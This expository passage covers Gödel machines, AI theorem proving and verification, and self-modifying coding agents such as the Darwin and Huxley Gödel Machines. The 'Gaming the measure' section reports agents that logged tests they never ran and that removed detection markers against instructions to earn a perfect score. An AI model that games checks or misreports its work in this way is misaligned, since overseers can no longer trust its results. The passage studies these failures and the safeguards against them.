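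In 2006, Schmidhuber addressed the related objection that automated theorem proving was very hard, since AI systems needed human help at the crucial points of any nontrivial proof. He replied that more and more important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, relied on automated search, and that existing provers didn't yet use his methods. He didn't quite predict that provers would improve, but if his reply was a bet on automated proving, it has turned out well. The progress came from language models rather than the systematic search he had designed.

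### Proving a theorem that someone has stated

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that two independently written proof checkers accepted it. A 76,000-line version followed five days later.

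Hardly anyone can yet claim to understand the argument discussed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A Gödel machine can act on any valid proof, even one that people don't understand, but it has to find its proofs alone, so the amount of human guidance matters more. Torres cites a report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months and guided it repeatedly. The report contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

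The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in only a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had carefully checked. The community only had to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. No such library contains a statement of how much reward a particular robot will receive after a software update.

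Even when a machine's task is to prove a stated theorem, its target theorem is about its own software. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and its reward is 1/t if it takes time t. To justify a rewrite, it must prove that the new software will settle the conjecture sooner. A system could be very good at number theory and still be unable to prove that, because how long a search will take is usually unknown until the search ends.

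### Proving that software meets a specification

Proofs about software have also become much easier to produce. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, built Aria, which asks a coding agent for a proof, checks it with the theorem prover Coq and returns any errors. They removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. Aria proved every lemma again, 79% of them at the first attempt. This took about 380 hours of model time, an average of just over five minutes per lemma, and the hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. Earlier systems for Coq had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, most of them about simpler programs.

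But experts had already broken the theory into those 4,257 statements and put them in a workable order. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents less help. The agents had to write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The proofs it missed often needed some fact about the whole project that it hadn't discovered. The number of completed projects matters more for a Gödel machine, because one missing step blocks a rewrite. These were models from mid-2026, so current ones probably do better.

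In five cases, an agent replaced a standard algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct but less efficient. The specifications allowed this because they didn't mention speed. A Gödel machine's utility function normally counts every step, so the same substitution could lower its utility.

The project closest to what a Gödel machine needs is a proof about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) starts from a formal model of the processor, which corresponds to Schmidhuber's hardware axioms, and the exact bytes of the compiled system, which correspond to his initial-state axioms. The proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each of the 6,657 lines of code in the system's core. AI agents wrote nearly all of the proof in 102 days, while the two researchers planned it and chose most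 of its main concepts. Whenever the researchers changed the code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, which is similar to the work a Gödel machine would have to do after each rewrite.

The main theorem about xv6 specifies what the system may output. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few error messages. A system that froze on starting would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to check that it responds. A Gödel machine's target theorem has to account for whether the machine produces output, because its utility depends on which rewards arrive and when.

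The project also shows how errors get into the assumptions. Besides eleven bugs in xv6 and its programs, the researchers found one in the published processor model, which in a Gödel machine would have been a false hardware axiom. Late in the project, they learned from an agent that their crash-recovery theorem was empty because it assumed that the computer received a fresh copy of the original disk at every restart, which left nothing to recover. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

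Writing a good specification is often harder than proving that code meets it. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software problems. About a quarter of its solutions that passed every test were still wrong for some inputs, which is a good argument for proofs. When the researchers supplied a correct formal specification, the share of problems it solved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the others usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper about AI-written security software, describes a similar case in which code mixed up the order of values when deriving a cryptographic key and still passed every proof.

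A Gödel machine's searcher can't weaken its target theorem in this way, because the builder fixes the theorem's form. But the builder still has to write the utility function and the environment axioms, which can have the same gaps.

### Replacing a sorting routine

Suppose a machine regularly sorts lists of 1,000 different items by insertion sort, which moves each item back to its place among the items before it. The searcher proposes merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then combines them. The number of comparisons each method makes depends on the order in which the items arrive:

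| Order of the 1,000 items | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Already sorted | 999 | about 4,900 |
| Random | about 251,000 on average | at most 8,977 |
| Reversed | 499,500 | about 5,000 |

To prove that the rewrite is worth making, the machine needs formal statements of:

- what both routines do, down to the individual instructions
- how much time and energy each instruction uses
- how many lists will arrive, and in what order their items will be
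- what the savings are worth and what the switch costs.

Current agents should be able to prove that the two routines always return the same list, and prove limits on the number of comparisons. The specification needs care if items can tie. If two customers have the same surname, for instance, a routine could swap them and still return a sorted list, but other parts of the software might depend on their original order.

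Proving how much time the rewrite saves is harder. On a real processor, the time an instruction takes depends on where its data is stored, so the builder would have to supply cautious upper and lower limits on that time.

Suppose the axioms state that the lists arrive in random order, that the energy for each comparison reduces the reward by a fixed amount, and that the switch reduces it by as much as ten million comparisons. Merge sort then saves at least 241,000 comparisons per list on average, enough to make up for the switch after 42 lists. If thousands of lists remain, simple arithmetic proves a net saving. The same rewrite would be a mistake if the lists usually arrived already sorted.

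As with other speed-ups, the machine must also account for the later rewrites that each version of the software might make. Everything in this example can be stated formally, but nobody has published this part of the proof for a working system.

### Changing a language model's training data

Now suppose the solver is a language model with a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The proposed rewrite adds physics textbooks to the training data and retrains the model from scratch. The machine earns 1 unit whenever a user marks an answer correct.

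The builder can formalise the training program, the data, the parameters' starting values and the way the hardware rounds numbers. The utility function is also simple, since it only counts the users' marks. A prover could use these axioms to show that the code performs the intended calculation, or that no test question appears in the training data.

In principle, a Gödel machine could prove how a new model will answer a given question, because training is a finite calculation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, that is 1.2 × 10^20 operations, so a proof with one line per operation would have 1.2 × 10^20 lines. No general shortcut is known, so training the model and testing it takes far less computation.

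The machine would still need information about what users will ask, which answers they will mark as correct, and how the textbooks will affect both. Nobody has a formal theory of any of these, so any axioms a builder wrote about them would be guesses.

Testing can replace some of this knowledge. Suppose the builder adds an axiom that users' questions are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution. The machine could plan to train the new model, try both models on 20,000 new questions, and install the new one only if its score is at least 3 percentage points higher. If the new model is no better, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits its chance of being installed to about 1 in 8,000. The machine can prove this bound before it starts training.

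However, this proves only that the plan is unlikely to install a worse model, not that the plan is worth carrying out. Suppose training and testing use resources worth 10,000 units, a million questions remain, and a successful change would raise the score by 5 percentage points, which is worth 50,000 units. The plan is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 20%. An engineer would estimate this chance from experience with similar models. A Gödel machine can do so only if its axioms connect results from those models to this one, and a builder who supplies such an axiom has already made the main judgement about whether textbooks help.

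The objection from Zhang, Hu and colleagues is largely right about learned programs. A better theorem prover wouldn't resolve it, because the missing facts about users can't be derived from mathematics.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Researchers have a similar dispute about whether formal proofs can make AI systems safe. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The model can include uncertainty, so the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

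Andrew Dickson, a critic of such proposals, argued the same year that proofs apply only to models of the world. Dickson thinks that the most serious risks involve people and physical systems too complicated to model in enough detail, and that nobody can be sure by inspection that a physical machine matches its formal description.

A safety proof of this kind has to establish less than a target theorem does. It only has to show that the rewritten program stays within a fixed limit, such as never altering certain files. The machine doesn't have to prove that the rewrite is an improvement or compare it with continuing to search.

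A builder can prove such a limit for every rewrite at once. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did something similar with a sandbox, a restricted mode in which xv6 can run unverified programs. They proved that no program in the sandbox can damage the core of the operating system or alter any files except those it was given open access to. A program could rewrite itself in the sandbox indefinitely without a new proof.

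This is good evidence for the supporters, at least where the danger can be described in terms of files and memory. But the sandboxed program can still print any text, including a fake command prompt that a user might mistake for a real one, and the theorem doesn't limit what the user then does. The theorem also depends on the processor model, in which the project had already found a mistake. The critics' argument is therefore strongest where harm would come through people or physical equipment.

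A sandbox also doesn't help the program decide which rewrites are useful, and a program that can't rewrite its own sandbox isn't a full Gödel machine.

### Which theorems to supply at the start

Schmidhuber closes by asking which theorems a builder should add to A. Recent work suggests a partial answer, at least for theorems about the machine's own software. Ye and colleagues found that helper theorems made up more than 70% of the lines of proof in a typical completed project, and that nearly all these projects reused at least one helper across several specifications. In the xv6 project, agents trying to verify the file system got stuck reasoning about the contents of individual disk blocks until the researchers made them reason about files and directories.

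A builder could therefore supply a library of theorems about what each routine does and how long it takes, stated in terms of larger units such as files and lists. If the builder has proved these theorems from the other axioms, they save time without adding risk. Ma and colleagues used a quicker method, writing axioms about existing functions and testing them on many inputs. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a Gödel machine might be unable to remove a false axiom that the tests missed. Either way, a theorem about a routine stops being useful when the machine replaces that routine.

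None of this supplies the missing axioms about the world. The builder could also use a language model as the first searcher, which would find many proofs that BIOPS could never reach in time. But the machine would then have to prove that this model won't soon find a better rewrite, which is very hard. Unless the axioms limit the possible reward, a machine whose searcher could prove the Riemann hypothesis might have more trouble justifying its first rewrite than a machine with a much weaker searcher.

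## Systems that keep the name and replace proof with testing

Since 2024, researchers have built several self-modifying programs named after the Gödel machine. Most are agents made of a language model and the code around it, such as prompts, tools and rules for when to retry. The agent rewrites this code, including at least part of the code that does the rewriting. None of these programs has to prove that a rewrite is useful, so Schmidhuber's guarantee that each rewrite is better than waiting doesn't apply to them.

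### Gödel Agent

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, come closest to the original design in how much the program may change. An ordinary learning agent has a policy π, which does the task, and a fixed learning algorithm I, which improves the policy. Gödel Agent updates both:

(new π, new I) = I(π, I, r, g)

Here r is the current policy's score and g is the goal written in plain language. In Schmidhuber's terms, π is the solver and I is the searcher.

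The agent runs in Python, which lets a program replace its own functions in memory while running. In each round, the language model can read the agent's code, measure the agent's score, write new code or start another round. The main function calls itself to begin a round, so new code takes effect from that round on.

No separate check determines whether a change stays. In the published algorithm, new code replaces the old as soon as the language model has written it. The model can then measure the score and undo a bad change, but the algorithm does not require it to.

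Using GPT-3.5, Gödel Agent solved 64.2% of a set of school mathematics problems. The best earlier method, which had a fixed learning algorithm, solved 53.4%. On three other tests, its lead over that method was at most 1.5 points. Yin and colleagues write that the original machine was proven able to find globally optimal solutions, which overstates the Global Optimality Theorem.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

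In the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, a new version of the agent never overwrites the old one. The system keeps an archive of working versions, and each iteration adds to it as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
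3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

The score therefore affects only how often an agent becomes a parent. Its weight in that choice is

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

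An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children has almost the same weight, 0.047.

Only 51.3% of the new agents in the main run could still edit code. If a machine with no other copies rewrote itself ten times at that failure rate, and the failures were independent, it would have about a 1 in 800 chance of still working. The Darwin system can tolerate such failures because it discards the broken copies.

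Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues used at most 200 of the benchmark's tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, so part of its apparent gain didn't carry over to the full benchmark.

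The control runs help to show where the gains came from:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The run in which the original agent wrote every change is the most relevant to Schmidhuber's design, because the part that makes improvements stayed the same. It still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench. Removing the archive, which isn't part of Schmidhuber's design, reduced the gain far more.

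The evidence that self-modification speeds up later self-modification is suggestive but not strong. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed modifier or no archive cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues also report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%.

The agent could not change its language model, the rules of the archive or how the system chose parents. Its improvements sometimes also worked with other models. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. But the best Polyglot agent gained only a little over one point with each of two other models.

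### Gaming the measure

Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes two kinds of misbehaviour. In one, an agent wrote a log of tests it had never run, and later treated the log as evidence that its code worked. Sakana AI calls this reward hacking, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as a hallucination that the language model tends to produce when its input is very long.

In the second, clearer case, the researchers gave the system a new goal of stopping the agents from inventing tool results. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the checker counted the result as invented. In a run of 150 iterations, one agent got the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. Another reached 1.67 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the checker's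 code from the agents, and they saw more cheating when they didn't hide it.

Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function were the checker's score, the machine might easily prove that removing the markers would raise its utility. The researchers caught the cheat because they could inspect every change in the archive.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

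The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing agents' scores with the best score among their descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation for the Darwin Gödel Machine was only 0.285, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a potential parent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It estimates the clade's quality by dividing the number of tasks the clade has passed by the number it has attempted. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A passes 30, and its two children pass 20 and 22. Agent B passes only 24, but its two children pass 33 and 36. A's clade has a pass rate of 40% and B's has 52%, so B is more likely to be the next parent.

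The system also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or give an existing one another task. Its formula gives about 55 agents after 800 task attempts. It adds every new agent to the tree without an acceptance test. At the end, it returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its own score.

Wang and colleagues removed results that would have given away the answer, then found a correlation of 0.778 between the clade estimate and the best descendant's score. This calculation gave more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the advantage over the Darwin system is much smaller, at 0.512 against 0.406.

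Starting from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks, the Huxley system found one that solved 34, and the Darwin system found one that solved 32. A difference of two tasks is weak evidence that the Huxley system finds better agents, but it used only 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin system.

Wang and colleagues also describe their best agent as human-level. On 207 tasks that the search had not used, it scored 40.1%, while a leading human-designed agent using the same language model scored 39.6%. This difference of one task supports the claim that the two perform equally well.

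*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents another system of self-improving coding agents, based on what its title calls "comparative evolution".

### What a perfect clade score would allow

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew an agent's true clade score could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The true score is the expected performance of the final agent the clade would produce, which differs from the clade's pass rate so far.

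The proof models the machine as making a series of choices between a parent and its newly modified child. Whichever agent it keeps produces the next child. When the machine has used up its modifications, it returns one of the last two agents. In this set-up, an agent's true clade score equals the expected final result of keeping that agent. The machine should therefore keep the agent with the higher score, or the parent if the scores are equal.

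Suppose the parent solves 50% of tasks and the child 45%, with ten modifications left. If keeping the parent would lead to a final agent that solves 55%, and keeping the child would lead to one that solves 60%, the machine should keep the child.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, with no rewards along the way.
- The tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
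- The machine's axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function.
- The number of modifications is limited and known, and each uses one unit of the budget.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.

These assumptions remove much of the original problem's difficulty, because a Gödel machine runs only once, earns rewards during that run and uses up part of that run whenever it searches.

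The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it follows almost directly from the definition of the clade score. Someone who knows the true score already has the answer the proof was supposed to provide. The theorem also doesn't establish how close the practical estimate comes to the true score. If a clade contains one agent that solves 70% of tasks and nine that solve 20%, all tested equally, its pass rate is 25%. The Huxley system reduces this gap by giving more tests to agents that do well, but it sets no limit on the remaining error.

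### Letting the tests change too

A system that relies on a fixed benchmark can improve itself only on tasks that have a good benchmark. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues develop evaluators, such as code reviewers, alongside the agents they judge. The system scores agents by their descendants, a method taken from the Huxley-Gödel Machine (University of Cambridge, *who evaluates the evaluator*, 2026).

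The search runs in epochs, periods during which the evaluator stays the same. At the end of each epoch, challengers compete with the evaluator on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected. A challenger replaces the evaluator only if it scores higher. The system then erases every result that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes scores from the two.

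If each candidate's estimated score is within η of its true score, the new evaluator can be at most 2η worse than the old one. If η is 3 points, for example, a replacement could lower the true score by up to 6 points.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the system used a code reviewer as well as the ordinary tests. Its best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a version with fixed evaluation. The language model, GPT-6 Astra at low effort, passed 68.8% without either system's improvements.

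Results are harder to interpret when an AI evaluator supplies the score. On Olympiad mathematics problems, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, and an existing human-designed prover averaged 4.07. But one of the three graders came from the evolving system. Without that grader, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08.

An evaluator can also be biased. One AI reviewer from the fixed-evaluation version accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was less accurate on the labelled papers than the lenient one.

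A Gödel machine may replace its utility function only if the change is justified under the present one. For a similar safeguard, the Red Queen system relies mainly on fixed examples, which keep the evaluators tied to human judgements or other known answers. This works only because the agents cannot rewrite the examples.

### Accepting a change at a limited risk

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine is the closest of these systems to the original because every change must pass a test before it takes effect. The test compares the candidate with the current program on newly drawn examples, and the candidate passes only if a program no better than the current one would be very unlikely to do so well.

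The builder first chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. One way to divide this risk is to allow test number k an error probability of

α_k = δ / (k × (k + 1))

If δ is 5%, the first test can have an error probability of at most 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These probabilities add up to no more than 5%, however many tests there are. So if the measure of utility stays the same and each test is valid, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is an improvement.

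This certainty takes a lot of evidence. Wu and colleagues' formula gives the number of examples that are enough for one simple test to have a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement. For an improvement of 5 percentage points, that is about 9,500 examples for the first candidate and 20,000 for the hundredth. An improvement of 1 point needs 25 times as many. Other tests can be more efficient, but the Darwin and Huxley systems often compared agents on 60 tasks or fewer. With 60 examples, the simple test would accept the first candidate only if it scored more than 35 points higher.

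Wu and colleagues tried the gate on an image classifier. Each test used 25,000 draws from a pool of images. The first candidate was right on 3,941 draws that the present classifier got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the present classifier got right, so the gate accepted it. On separate images, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but in the test it did better on 401 draws and worse on 405, so the gate rejected it. These results show that the procedure works in practice, though two tests can't show how often it makes mistakes.

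In a larger simulation of 2,000 runs, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical integration routine. When the program accepted any candidate that did better on eight examples, 76.5% of runs included at least one harmful change. With the gate, no run included a harmful change and the final results were slightly better, but the program needed about nine times as many tests. A plain 5% test for every candidate also made no errors and needed fewer tests than the gate. The simulation therefore supports confirming changes on new examples, but not the shrinking error limits in particular.

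In a second simulation, the shrinking limits reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the avoided errors were changes with no effect, and the final results were worse because the gate also rejected more of the useful changes.

Later tests can eventually become so strict that progress stops. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence each test can provide is suitably limited, the gate will accept only a finite number of changes, even if the program runs forever. The theorem doesn't give a useful estimate of when the last change will come.

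### Comparing the guarantees

| Evidence for a rewrite | What it establishes about this rewrite | What it establishes about later rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | The new program passed a certain share of the tests | Nothing certain, though the descendants' scores may help to predict them |
| Statistical bound | It is probably better on average by a fixed measure, with a known limit on the risk of error | The total risk of ever accepting a change that isn't better stays below δ |
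| Proof of the target theorem | If the axioms are sound, switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search | The expected utility includes their effects, but any one of them may still do harm |

Suppose a rewrite raises an agent's coding score by 5 points but makes its code so tangled that every later change fails. A benchmark would favour this rewrite, and the statistical gate would probably accept it too, given enough examples, because the agent is better at the tasks. The Huxley system would lower its estimate of the agent's clade after several descendants failed. A Gödel machine would have to account for the lost improvements before making the rewrite.

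The statistical bound solves the problem Yudkowsky described, in which small risks add up over many rewrites. With Wu and colleagues' shrinking limits, the total risk of a mistake stays below 5% however many rewrites there are. But the bound doesn't limit how bad a mistake could be. A mistake might make the program slightly worse or destroy it.

Löb's theorem doesn't block this guarantee, because the program never has to prove that its own future decisions will be good. People prove the guarantee for a gate that the program can't change. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the gate, the test data and the record of used-up risk outside the program's control. If the program could replace the gate, someone would need a separate argument that the new gate was reliable. If the program had to supply that argument itself, it would again face the problem of trusting its successor.
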